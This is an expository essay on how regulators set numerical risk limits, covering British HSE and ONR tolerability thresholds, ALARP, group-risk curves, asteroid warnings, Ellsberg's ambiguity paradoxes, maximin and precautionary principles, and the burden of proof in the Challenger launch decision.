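The break-even rule adds up everyone's gains and losses, so a plan can pass even if it puts a very large risk on a few people. Suppose a plant would bring its customers benefits worth £50 million a year but give each of 20 neighbours a 1 in 50 chance of dying every year. The expected loss is 0.4 deaths a year, or £400,000 at the £1 million per death that British regulators used in 2001. The plant passes easily, though few people would think this fair to the neighbours.

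The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates industrial safety in Britain. Its report *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) says that fixed limits start from the premise that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. HSE objects that weighing costs against benefits does not by itself cap the risk to any one person. HSE also wanted different regulators to treat similar risks similarly, and wanted to assure the public that economic pressure would not let industry impose intolerable risks.

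That pressure is strongest when a project is late or a plant is earning money. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which took over nuclear licensing from HSE, addresses one form of it in its consultation draft of *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026). If an operator runs a plant for one month at a risk equivalent to 1 in 1,000 a year, and at almost no risk for the other eleven, the average for the year is 1 in 12,000, which is within the British limit for the public. ONR tells its inspectors not to accept a case that relies only on such averaging, and to be wary of operators who keep extending a supposedly short period of high risk.

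The limits have exceptions. HSE accepts that emergency services may run intolerable risks for a short time to save lives. ONR may let an old plant keep running above a limit if its operator has no reasonably practicable way to reduce the risk in the short term and has a plan to reduce it later.

### The main numerical limits

The table lists the main limits. The nuclear figures for the United States and the Netherlands come from an international survey by Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp (2026) in *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment*.

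| Regime | Risk covered | Level | Origin of the number | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK industry, workers | Death of a worker | Unacceptable above 1 in 1,000 a year | Highest risk that large groups of workers ordinarily accept | Guideline |
| UK industry, public | Death of a member of the public who has the risk imposed on them | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year | A tenth of the workers' figure | Guideline |
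| UK industry, both groups | Death of an individual | Broadly acceptable below 1 in a million a year | Everyday risks that people ignore | Guideline |
| UK nuclear | Accidents at one site that kill 100 or more people, at once or eventually | Unacceptable above 1 in 100,000 a year; no further regulatory effort below 1 in 10 million | HSE's framework for industry | Guidance to inspectors |
| US nuclear (1986) | Prompt death from an accident, for an average person within about a mile | 1 in 2 million a year | 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other accidents | Policy objective |
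| US nuclear (1986) | Death from cancer, for people within ten miles | 1 in 500,000 a year | 0.1 per cent of the risk of cancer from all other causes | Policy objective |
| Large aircraft | Each failure that would be catastrophic | 1 in a billion per flight hour | Past accident rate, divided among about 100 failures | Guidance on meeting a binding rule |
| Dutch nuclear | Death of a person off site | 1 in a million a year | 1 per cent of the death rate at the safest age | Regulator's criterion |
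| Dutch nuclear | Accidents that kill *n* people off site, for *n* above 10 | 1 in 1,000*n*² a year | Set to fall faster than deaths rise | Regulator's criterion |

HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992) explains how HSE chose the British figures. Accident statistics showed that only fishermen and small groups such as divers and helicopter pilots faced a risk of death at work above about 1 in 1,000 a year. HSE judged that no single plant should expose a member of the public to more than a tenth of that risk, or 1 in 10,000 a year, which happened to equal the average risk of dying in traffic. One in a million was roughly the risk of electrocution at home, which does not change how people behave. An inquiry into a proposed reactor at Hinkley Point had suggested a limit of 1 in 100,000 for the public. HSE adopted that as a benchmark for new nuclear power stations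 but kept 1 in 10,000 as the limit for industry as a whole.

Regulators derived the aviation figure from the record of airliners, which had about one serious accident per million flight hours. Failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of those, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that about 100 different system failures could be catastrophic and allowed each an equal share of that rate, or one per billion hours. The binding rule requires only that such failures be "extremely improbable", and the number appears in official guidance. If all 100 failures were exactly at the limit, a pilot who flew 900 hours a year would face a risk of about 1 in 11,000 a year from them, roughly a tenth of the British limit for workers.

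All these numbers derive from risks people already ran, so they are little help in judging whether a particular activity is worth its risk. They also differ between countries for the same kind of machine. According to Gordon and colleagues, the American objective for damage to a reactor's core is 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, and the Dutch limit is 1 in a million. The regulators in Belgium, Germany, Spain and Sweden set no numerical criteria. Moving a reactor to another country would not change its risk a hundredfold, so much of the difference must come from regulatory philosophy.

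### Cutting risks between the limits

British limits rarely decide a case by themselves. In 1999–2000, mining had an annual death rate of about 1 in 14,600 workers and construction about 1 in 21,400, both far below the 1 in 1,000 limit. Most of the practical effect comes from the rule that operators must make risks between the unacceptable and broadly acceptable levels "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

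The legal test comes from *Edwards v. The National Coal Board* (1949). The court put the risk on one side of the scale and the money, time and trouble needed to avert it on the other. An operator may refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. In the notation of the break-even formula, with *g* for the disproportion the law requires, the operator must take the precaution when

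$$p > \frac{C}{g\,eL}$$

If *g* is 1, this is the ordinary break-even rule. If *g* is 3, the operator has to act at a third of the ordinary threshold.

Suppose a chemical plant exposes each of 1,000 neighbours to a 1 in 50,000 chance of death a year, which is inside the middle band. A new shut-off system would halve that risk for 20 years, preventing 0.01 deaths a year, or 0.2 in total. At £1 million per death prevented, and without discounting future benefits, that is worth £200,000. If the system costs £150,000, the operator must install it. If it costs £5 million, 25 times the benefit, the operator can reasonably refuse. If it costs £500,000, whether the operator must install it depends on whether two and a half times the benefit is grossly disproportionate.

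No statute or court has given *g* a value. In evidence to the Sizewell B inquiry in the 1980s, HSE suggested up to 3 for risks to workers, and from 2 for low risks to the public up to 10 for high ones. On those figures, the £500,000 system is a borderline case. If the neighbours' risk had been above 1 in 10,000, the operator would have had to reduce it or close, whatever the cost. The company's ability to pay makes no difference in either case, because HSE wants to hold all companies to the same standard.

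Operators seldom need to do this calculation. HSE expects them to start with established good practice, such as a guard on a machine, and assumes that whoever adopted the practice struck the right balance. The calculation matters mainly for large investments and new kinds of plant, where no established practice exists.

In some cases, HSE's limit also depends on cost. HSE generally advises against building new houses where a nearby chemical plant would expose residents to a risk of death above 1 in 100,000 a year. This limit is ten times stricter than the one for people who already live beside a plant. Refusing permission for unbuilt houses costs much less than rebuilding a plant, so the break-even probability is lower.

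### Accidents that kill many people at once

A limit on individual risk does not distinguish a thousand people who each run a separate 1 in 100,000 risk from a thousand people whom one accident would kill together with the same probability. The expected toll is 0.01 deaths a year in both cases, but many regulators set an additional limit for the second. They usually express it on a frequency-number curve, which plots the frequency *F* of accidents that kill at least *N* people against *N*. With both scales logarithmic, the typical limit is a straight line:

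$$F(N)=\frac{k}{N^{a}}$$

If the slope *a* is 1, accidents ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare, and *N* times *F* stays constant. The Dutch formula has a slope of 2. It allows accidents that kill 10 people once in 100,000 years, 100 people once in 10 million years, and 1,000 people once in a billion years. Under this limit, an accident that kills 1,000 people therefore counts as 10,000 times as bad as one that kills 10, although it kills only 100 times as many people.

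A steep slope makes sense if large accidents do harm that the death toll leaves out. HSE pointed out in 1992 that a very large nuclear accident could also make land and buildings unusable. But the slope only approximates those losses, and it can have perverse effects when the limit applies to each site separately. The Dutch formula allows 100 small plants that each threaten ten people to cause a total of about 0.01 expected deaths a year, 10,000 times as many as it allows for one plant that threatens 1,000. Estimating the additional harm directly and including it in the loss would avoid this problem.

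The British limits came from HSE's studies of the refineries and chemical stores on Canvey Island, in the Thames, in the 1970s and 1980s. After safety improvements there, ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. On that basis, HSE treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is more likely than 1 in 5,000 a year. With a slope of 1, that would allow 100 deaths once in 10,000 years. ONR's limit for nuclear sites is ten times stricter. HSE had argued that society might reasonably ask for less risk where it has some choice about accepting the hazard, as it does with nuclear power.

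The Dutch limit for 100 deaths appears to be a hundred times stricter again, but the two regulators count different deaths. ONR includes cancers that appear decades later, whereas the Dutch group limit includes only deaths from doses high enough to kill directly. A release that eventually caused 100 fatal cancers but no early deaths would count only towards the British limit.

These limits don't help with the largest catastrophes. An event with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing everyone would just meet the British limit for individual risk, even though the expected toll would be about 800,000 deaths a year. The group limits become too strict when extended to 8 billion deaths. A line with a slope of 1 through HSE's figure would allow a probability of about one in a trillion a year, and the Dutch formula would allow about 1.6 in 10²³. No analysis could show that a risk was that low,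 because the chance of a flaw in the analysis would be far larger. HSE itself restricts its figure to major industrial installations and doubts that it suits even burst dams.

### Means, upper bounds and required margins

Two regulators with the same limit can reach opposite decisions if one compares it with the mean estimate and the other with an upper bound. The American policy of 1986 specifies mean estimates, which are the right choice for comparing expected losses. ONR asks for best estimates because HSE derived the limits from real accident statistics, and a deliberately pessimistic estimate would not be comparable with them. Where a best estimate is not feasible, ONR accepts reasonably cautious assumptions, but its draft suggests checking how they combine. Three assumptions that each overstate the risk threefold would together overstate it 27-fold.

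Elsewhere, a one-in-a-million risk figure may be an upper bound. The actual risk is then probably much lower and could be zero, according to teaching material from the Open University. A one-in-a-million limit is therefore stricter when it applies to an upper bound than when it applies to a mean.

British nuclear regulators have also made allowances for what they could not calculate. The first version of HSE's nuclear document, in 1988, put the calculated chance of an uncontrolled release at about one in a million a year. HSE allowed for the true chance being up to ten times higher because of human error and other omissions from the calculation. Ten is also the highest multiple that Benjamin and colleagues suggested for new rockets. HSE also assesses the risk to imaginary people in the worst position, such as a child who is always in the nearest house, so most real neighbours face less risk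 than the estimate.

The Netherlands has made analysts of chemical sites use a prescribed computer program and manual. This stops an operator from choosing whichever model gives the lowest risk estimate, but any mistake in the official model affects every site.

Aviation regulators limit the average probability of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. They also require that no single failure, however improbable, can cause a catastrophe, so an optimistic failure rate is not enough to get a design approved. For software, they require developers to follow stricter writing and checking procedures where a failure would be most dangerous. They do not require a failure rate for software, because nobody could test a program long enough to demonstrate a rate as low as one in a billion per flight hour.

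The strictest requirements apply only to failures the manufacturer classifies as catastrophic. Boeing gave a lower rating to the unintended activation of a flight-control program on the 737 MAX because it assumed pilots would quickly recognise and counter it. The program contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

When nobody can estimate an accident's probability with any confidence, HSE assumes that the accident will happen and concentrates on how bad the consequences would be. ONR's inspectors may likewise concentrate on the hazard when knowledge of the risk is poor. The numerical limits therefore have the least influence on decisions when the probabilities are most uncertain.

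### The warning about asteroid 2024 YR4

Institutions can also fix a threshold for issuing a warning. The International Asteroid Warning Network, a group of observatories and space agencies, agreed to issue one whenever an object more than 10 metres across had over a 1 per cent chance of hitting the Earth. Astronomers discovered asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024 and estimated it to be 40 to 90 metres across, large enough to devastate a city. On 29 January 2025, the network announced a 1.3 per cent chance of impact on 22 December 2032. NASA's estimate reached 3.1 per cent on 18 February, but by 24 February new observations had reduced it to 0.004 per cent, and the alert ended.

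When an asteroid is going to miss, it is normal for the estimated probability of impact to rise and then collapse. Early observations leave a wide range of possible paths, and the Earth covers a small part of it. Better observations narrow the range, so the Earth covers a larger share and the probability rises as long as the Earth is still inside. Once the range no longer includes the Earth, the probability falls almost to zero.

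The warning was a false alarm, as most warnings at such a low threshold should be, and it mainly took up telescope time and caused some public anxiety. The network recommends that governments start preparing on the ground only when the probability exceeds 10 per cent and the possible impact is within 20 years. This is consistent with the break-even rule, which sets a lower threshold for a cheap response than for an expensive one. Because the network had published its threshold in advance, its members did not have to decide in January whether this asteroid was worth alarming people about.

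### Whether a risk can be acceptable in itself

The practice of deriving limits from risks people already run owes much to the American engineer Chauncey Starr. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), Starr compared the death rate per hour of various activities with their benefits, measured in money. He concluded that, for the same benefit, people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, as from those society imposes, such as electric power. He also found that the acceptable risk rose roughly with the cube of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

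The British figures imply a smaller difference between chosen and imposed risks. HSE put the annual risk of five hours' solo rock climbing every weekend at 1 in 100, which is a hundred times the limit for an industrial risk imposed on the public. The limit for workers, who have some choice and are paid, is only ten times the public limit.

Starr's method assumes that people approve of the risks they live with, but they may not know about those risks or be able to avoid them. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues tested the assumption in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978) by asking people in Oregon about 30 activities and technologies. Respondents thought most were too risky at their current level, but they did hold imposed risks to a stricter standard, as Starr had found.

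In *Acceptable Risk* (1981), Fischhoff and colleagues argued that no level of risk is acceptable in itself. People choose between options, and the risk is only one feature of each. A power station that gives its neighbours a 1 in 20,000 risk might be a good choice if the alternative is a coal plant whose smoke would kill more people, but it would be a bad choice if a cheap filter could remove nine-tenths of the risk. Its risk is within the British limit either way, so the limit cannot distinguish the two cases.

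Regulators have partly accepted this. According to a French-language paper on HSE's methods, published by the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, some risks are indeed too high to allow, but there is no general level of acceptable risk below that limit, and a risk that is easy to reduce is never acceptable. ALARP applies the same idea by requiring the operator to consider the filter, though not the coal plant. HSE defends that restriction with the example of a railway. Raising fares to pay for safety might push passengers into cars, which are more dangerous, but a railway company cannot predict or control that. HSE thinks the government should consider such effects.

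This division of work is reasonable if someone does make the wider comparison. The criticism is strongest against using a limit to show that an activity is worthwhile, which no limit can do. It is weaker against using a limit to cap what a few people have to bear for everyone else's benefit, because the neighbours in the earlier example have a complaint even if the plant is the best option for society. The two uses are easy to confuse. HSE wrote its 2001 document to explain its own decisions, but Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues say in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that industry now uses it widely.

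### Changes to nuclear limits in 2025 and 2026

Britain and the United States have recently begun revising their nuclear rules to build reactors faster. In November 2025, the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) called British regulation overly conservative and recommended that the government, rather than individual regulators, define how much risk is tolerable. The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) responded in March with a plan for an expert panel to clarify how the nuclear industry should apply HSE's framework. It left the framework and the legal radiation dose limits unchanged.

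The government's main example of excessive caution is ONR's target of 0.02 millisieverts a year for the public's dose from a nuclear site. The average dose from all sources is 2.6 millisieverts a year. The standard model of radiation assumes that harm is proportional to dose, with roughly a 5 per cent chance of fatal cancer per sievert, so 0.02 millisieverts carries a risk of one in a million, the boundary of the broadly acceptable region. The average dose carries a risk of about 1.3 in 10,000, slightly more than HSE would tolerate from a single plant. This comparison supports the government's view that spending heavily to reduce doses below 0.02 millisieverts achieves little. It is less useful for setting the upper limit, because most of the average dose does not come from risks that businesses impose on the public.

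ONR's draft principles, published in July 2026, keep 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million as the levels for an individual's risk of death from accidents. The draft renames the lower level from "basic safety objective" to "regulatory focus level", and says inspectors should not treat it as a target or seek improvements when the risk is already below it. *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (nuclear-news, 2026) reports that ONR expected to publish the final version in December.

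The change to ALARP may have the greatest practical effect. In February, ONR (2026) welcomed nine agreed principles for applying ALARP, and the government plans to define "grossly disproportionate" in law. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that the taskforce recommended a test the firm had proposed, based on what is proportionate to the risk rather than on whether the cost is grossly disproportionate. If the law required only that benefits exceed costs, the £500,000 shut-off system would no longer be a borderline case, and the operator could refuse it. The limits at either end of the band would stay the same, but people inside it would have less protection.

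Supporters and critics of the reform both appeal to alternatives, as Fischhoff and colleagues recommended. The government argues that regulators could not consider nuclear power's benefits for the climate and national security, and plans to let ONR do so. Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone object in Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026) that the government never compared nuclear power with cheaper and faster alternatives. Their objection is fair, because regulators who count a reactor's benefits should measure them against the best alternative.

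In May 2025, the US president ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to rewrite its rules and to reconsider both the proportional model of radiation harm and the American counterpart of ALARP. Joslin, Rowell and colleagues (2026), in *Nuclear power's new rule book*, argue that the commission must now combine safety risk with other costs and benefits to be as efficient as Congress expects. Gordon and colleagues report that the commission has adopted a licensing approach that applies to any type of reactor and uses the risk to the public directly, whereas earlier practice relied mainly on the frequency of core damage. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) supports faster and more consistent licensing but warns that the changes must not damage public confidence in the commission's independence.

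## Precautionary rules and the burden of proof

A limit on risk is useful only if someone can estimate the risk well enough to tell whether it exceeds the limit. For a new technology, informed people may put the chance of disaster anywhere from 0.01 to 5 per cent. Suppose that launching it would bring a benefit of 10 but might cause a disaster costing 1,000. The break-even probability is then 1 per cent. Someone who thinks every probability in the range is equally likely gets a mean of 2.5 per cent and should hold the technology back. Someone who spreads the likelihood evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that the true figure is as likely to lie between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent as between 0.1 and 1 per cent, gets a mean of 0.8 per cent and should launch. If nothing favours one assumption over the other, the decision maker faces ambiguity, which means that the evidence does not determine a single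 probability.

### Ellsberg's urns

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Daniel Ellsberg asked readers to imagine two urns of 100 balls. The first holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the second holds red and black balls in an unknown proportion. Drawing the colour you bet on wins $100. Most people don't mind which colour they bet on, but with either colour they would rather draw from the first urn.

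No probabilities fit these choices. Preferring the first urn for red implies that red has less than a 50 per cent chance in the second, and preferring it for black implies the same about black, but the two chances must add up to 100 per cent.

Ellsberg's other example uses a single urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion.

| Winning colours | Chance of winning |
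|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 |
| Black | between 0 and 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | between 1/3 and 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 |

People commonly prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". The second pair of bets differs from the first only in that yellow also wins in both. According to the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, adding the same thing to both options should not change which one a person prefers. Ellsberg collected his answers informally, but he found that many people, including Savage, kept to their choices after thinking the principle over.

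People will accept worse odds to avoid ambiguity, but only up to a point. Many would still bet on red from the known urn if it held 49 red balls and 51 black, but would switch to the unknown urn if the known urn's odds became bad enough.

### Acting on the worst credible probability

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler turned this attitude into a decision rule in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a 1986 working paper that they published in 1989. The decision maker has a set *C* of credible probability distributions instead of one. Each option *f* gets the lowest expected utility that any of them gives it, and the option with the highest score wins:

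$$V(f)=\min_{P\in C} E_P[u(f)]$$

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions will choose as if by this rule. Most of the conditions are standard, but the distinctive one is that a person who is indifferent between two options must like a random mixture of them at least as much as either one. With the unknown urn, tossing a coin to decide whether to bet on red or black gives a 50 per cent chance of winning whatever the urn holds, so the mixture removes the ambiguity.

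In the launch example, holding back is worth 0 and launching is worth 10 − 1,000*p*. The rule sets *p* to its worst credible value, 5 per cent, which makes launching worth −40, so the decision maker holds back. The table compares this rule with others.

| Rule | Value of launching | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value, with a mean of 0.8 per cent | +2 | Launch |
| Worst credible probability (5 per cent) | −40 | Hold back |
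| Equal weight on 5 per cent and 0.01 per cent | −15 | Hold back |
| Worst outcome (plain maximin) | −990 | Hold back |
| Equal weight on the best and worst outcomes | −490 | Hold back |

Plain maximin chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad, regardless of probability. If new research lowered the top of the range to 0.5 per cent, the decision under the worst-credible-probability rule would change to launching. Maximin would still require holding back, even if the chance of disaster were known to be one in a trillion.

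The last row uses a rule associated with the economist Leonid Hurwicz, which takes a weighted average of the best and worst outcomes. It favours launching only if the weight on the worst outcome is below 1 per cent, the same as the break-even probability. The weight is used in the calculation as a probability would be, but it reflects the decision maker's pessimism instead of evidence. As Ellsberg noted, neither maximin nor Hurwicz's rule can explain the urn choices, because every bet has the same best and worst outcomes ($100 and nothing).

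Ellsberg's own suggestion was to combine the best estimate with the worst credible expectation:

$$\rho\times\text{best estimate}+(1-\rho)\times\text{worst credible expectation}$$

Here *ρ* is the person's confidence in the estimate, from 0 to 1. If the expected value of launching is +2 on the best estimate and the worst credible expectation is −40, launching is the better choice only if *ρ* is above about 0.95.

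Ellsberg anticipated the objection that this counts the worst possibilities twice, since the best estimate already weights them properly. The objection holds if the decision maker can defend those weights. In the launch example, two reasonable-looking ways of setting them lead to opposite choices, so the proper weights are hard to determine.

A more serious difficulty is deciding which probabilities are credible. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem derives the range from a person's choices, so a regulator can't use it to choose which experts to include. If one alarmed expert says 5 per cent and everyone else says at most 0.5 per cent, the decision depends on whether the regulator includes that expert. The rule also favours familiar activities, whose risks people believe they know. Ellsberg warned that this confidence may be misplaced, and that caution about ambiguity can mean continuing current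 practice at high risk.

Often the same choice is best across the whole range of estimates. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls a choice objectively rational if it is at least as good as the alternative under every credible probability. If the range in the launch example were 2 to 5 per cent, holding back would be the better choice at every estimate. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives a similar example in *‘We simply do not know’*. A regulation that costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion is worth having, even if nobody can say where in that range the benefits will fall. People who disagree about a risk should therefore first check whether the break-even probability lies inside their range.

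### When the worst outcome should decide

The philosopher John Rawls used maximin to argue for his principles of justice, and economists objected that only someone with infinite risk aversion would follow it. John Harsanyi illustrated the objection in 1975 with a New Yorker who has two job offers. One job is dull and badly paid, and the other is excellent but in Chicago and requires a flight the next day. The worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so someone following maximin would take the dull job, however safe flying is.

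Stephen Gardiner (2006) accepted that maximin is a poor general rule and set out when it does make sense, building on conditions that Rawls had given. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* lists four:

1. Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes. This excludes Harsanyi's flight, since the risk of a crash is well known.
2. The decision maker cares little for gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees. Otherwise caution could mean giving up something very valuable.
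3. The options that maximin rejects have outcomes that are unacceptable. If the worst outcome is merely disappointing, avoiding it has no special claim to priority.
4. The outcomes are realistic. Without this condition, anyone could block a plan by inventing a disaster.

When all four conditions hold, taking the risk means gambling something essential for a gain you barely care about, with no idea of the odds. Gardiner illustrates this with a choice between two options. One will either pay you $100 or get you shot, and the other will either pay you $50 or earn you a slap on the wrist. He thinks climate change also meets the conditions because the climate system is too complex for reliable probabilities, the damage could be catastrophic, and the world economy can manage the cost of stabilising emissions.

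The argument depends mostly on the second condition, and Sunstein doubts that it often holds. Nobody needs a special rule to justify removing a possible catastrophe when doing so costs almost nothing. Real precautions tend to be expensive. He argues, for example, that very fast cuts in emissions would raise energy prices and increase poverty. A society that faced twenty possible catastrophes of unknown probability might also spend everything on the first and have nothing left for lesser but still serious harms that were 90 per cent likely.

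The fourth condition reintroduces probability, because calling a threat realistic means judging that its chance is above some level, even if nobody can say exactly what the chance is. Gardiner's rule therefore also has an unstated decision threshold.

Sunstein rejects Harsanyi's objection for cases where no probabilities exist, because risk aversion is an attitude to known odds. But he concedes that such cases are rare and that regulators can usually at least put bounds on a probability. Maximin ignores those bounds, so where they exist, the worst credible probability is a better guide. It allows caution about disputed risks without requiring a ban on all flights.

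People who agree to avoid the worst may still disagree about what counts as the worst. Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, counts both maximin and minimax regret as expressions of precaution. Minimax regret picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Sven Ove Hansson used the example of a dying lake to show how the two rules can conflict. Adding iron acetate might save the lake, might be unnecessary, or might fail. The example assigns a value of −12 to the lake's death and −5 to the chemical's harm to animals that drink there.

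| | Iron saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Under maximin, the better choice is to do nothing, because its worst outcome is −12, compared with −17 for adding the iron. Minimax regret favors adding the iron, because treating the lake needlessly loses 5, while failing to save it loses 7. In the notation for false alarms and missed hazards, minimax regret requires a precaution whenever *M* is greater than *F*, as the break-even rule does when the hazard has a 50% chance of being real.

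*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that risk avoidance is a better basis for precaution than dislike of ambiguity. Risk avoidance means giving worse outcomes extra weight even when their probabilities are known. If scientists established that a risk was exactly 4 per cent, someone who dislikes only ambiguity would no longer have a reason for extra caution, but a risk-avoiding person still would.

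### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle in environmental policy is less exact than any of these rules. The governments that adopted the Rio Declaration in 1992 agreed that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This weak version of the principle rules out one bad argument for doing nothing, but it sets no minimum probability of harm for taking action. The break-even rule satisfies it, since that rule can justify a precaution when the probability of harm is far below certainty.

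About 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists wrote a stronger version of the precautionary principle at the Wingspread conference in 1998. It says people should take precautions when an activity threatens health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect. It also puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. The Rio Declaration requires only cost-effective measures, a limit that *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* finds missing from some stronger formulations.

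Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, calls the weak version of the precautionary principle sensible. He has since called it trivial, arguing that everyone already accepts it. But regulators seem not to have always accepted it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they often disregarded possible harms, such as lung disease from asbestos, because nobody had yet proved the causal link.

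Sunstein (2003) directs his main criticism at strong precaution, which he takes to demand regulation of anything that might endanger people or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. Every option carries some such risk, including regulation. Genetically modified crops might harm people who eat them, but banning the crops might deprive very poor people of cheap food, so the principle forbids both growing the crops and banning them. He thinks people overlook this because they neglect how a regulation affects the rest of the system, and because vivid dangers distract them from how probable each harm is.

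Defenders reply that few people hold such an extreme principle. Most versions apply only to serious harms, and the dangers on the two sides are seldom equal. The philosopher Daniel Steel built this reply into a procedure. A usable version of the principle must specify the harm that triggers it, how much evidence of that harm is needed, and the precaution to take. Steel then adds a requirement of proportionality, which has two parts:

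- **Consistency:** the principle must not also forbid the precaution that it recommends.
- **Efficiency:** among the precautions that pass this test, people should choose the least costly.

To apply this to the crops, a regulator chooses a safety target, such as no serious harm to health. If the mere possibility of harm is enough evidence, the principle both recommends a ban because of possible allergies and forbids it because of possible hunger. The regulator therefore raises the standard of evidence until the contradiction disappears, but no further. If there is good evidence that a ban would cause hunger and only speculation about allergies, the principle now forbids the ban. If there is also good evidence that one crop causes allergies, the regulator can look for a smaller measure that causes no hunger, such as testing each crop before sale.

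Steel's procedure answers the claim that precaution must contradict itself, but it is less useful when the evidence is equally good on both sides and no smaller measure is available. The regulator then has to compare the severity and likelihood of the two harms, a comparison the precautionary principle was meant to make unnecessary.

Sunstein (2006) also proposed his own principle in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, which recommends precautions against the worst outcome when that outcome would be catastrophic. His three grounds are that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, that politicians put off measures with immediate costs and much later benefits, and that some probabilities are unknown. The first two are reasons to apply the break-even rule properly, and only the third is a reason to depart from it.

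*'We simply do not know'* makes the case for maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome, depend on how much worse the worst outcome is and how much people give up by avoiding it. In one example, a technology might bring $2 billion a year or lose $10 million, and the probabilities are unknown. Maximin would ban it, which seems foolish if society can easily absorb a $10 million loss. Maximin would be much more attractive if the worst outcome were a matter of life and death and the cautious option offered nearly the same benefits.

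### The burden of proof as a threshold

Wingspread's rule about the burden of proof sets a threshold. Suppose a company has tested a new product 30 times without causing harm. By the rule of three, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 10 per cent. On the same evidence, a regulator who requires proof of safety, defined as a rate below 1 per cent, will reject the product, but one who allows products unless they are shown to be dangerous will approve it.

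Each regulator would change its default given enough proof, and the default determines the decision when the evidence falls between their two thresholds. Fewer cases fall in this range as evidence accumulates. After 300 tests without harm, for example, the first regulator would approve the product too. The burden of proof therefore matters most for new technologies, about which little evidence exists.

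The break-even rule has one threshold and needs no default. If a missed hazard is much worse than a false alarm, the threshold is low, and asking the proponent to show safety is a rough way of applying it. If delay would do more harm than the product could, the burden of proof should fall on the product's opponents. Neither side can reasonably demand certainty. Defenders of strong precaution generally ask for proof of safety up to some standard, and choosing that standard sets the threshold. Critics sometimes assume that strong precaution requires absolute proof, which would stop all progress.

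Ordinary scientific practice can put the burden of proof on people who warn of danger, even if no one intends it to. In a standard statistical test, scientists assume that a chemical has no effect and reject that assumption only if the data against it are strong. They do this to avoid accepting false claims. If a regulator uses the same test to decide whether a chemical is safe to sell, weak data count in the chemical's favour. Toxicologists partly correct for this by taking a dose that seems acceptable in animals and usually dividing it by 100 to set an acceptable dose for people, until they have better information.

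The burden of proof also affects how much evidence people produce. A company that must show its product is safe has a reason to test it, but may prefer not to know the risks if the product is legal until someone proves harm. Alessandra Arcuri suggests sharing the burden, with opponents providing some evidence of a serious threat and proponents supplying basic information about the activity before they get approval. This would stop opponents from blocking a product on speculation alone and companies from benefiting by not investigating the risks.

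### The night before the *Challenger* launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, NASA managers held a teleconference with Morton Thiokol, the Utah company that made the Shuttle's booster rockets. The next morning's launch would be much colder than any before it. Thiokol's engineers warned that the cold could harden the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster joints and lead to disaster. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, the engineers had been discussing problems with these seals for years. The company's first written recommendation was not to launch below 53°F, the lowest temperature at which the seals had flown.

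Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, Bob Lund, had accepted his engineers' argument. The Online Ethics Center records that he reversed his position under pressure from NASA and Thiokol's management, and voted to fly. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch.

The engineers could not prove that the seals would fail. Seals had been damaged on a flight at 75°F as well as on cold ones, and no Shuttle had been lost. Lund and the engineer Roger Boisjoly later testified that the usual burden of proof had been reversed that night. Thiokol normally had to show that its boosters were ready to fly, but this time it was trying to prove that they were not.

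The full flight record was more worrying than the cases people discussed. All four earlier flights with seals at 63°F or below had seal damage, compared with three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, there would be only about a 1 in 300 chance that the seven damaged flights included all four of the coldest. But all four had returned safely, so the record did not show that a launch at around 30°F would end in disaster. This evidence required waiting under the rule "stop unless shown safe" but allowed a launch under "proceed unless shown dangerous."

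The break-even rule gives a clear answer even after allowing for a lot of doubt. Suppose that losing the Shuttle and its crew was 1,000 times as bad as waiting a few days for warmer weather. Waiting was then worthwhile if the cold added more than 0.1 percentage points to the risk, which is a tenth of the ordinary risk of about 1 in 100 estimated by NASA's working engineers. Someone who would delay only when 95 per cent sure of disaster is acting as if a few days' delay were almost as bad as losing the Shuttle and its crew.

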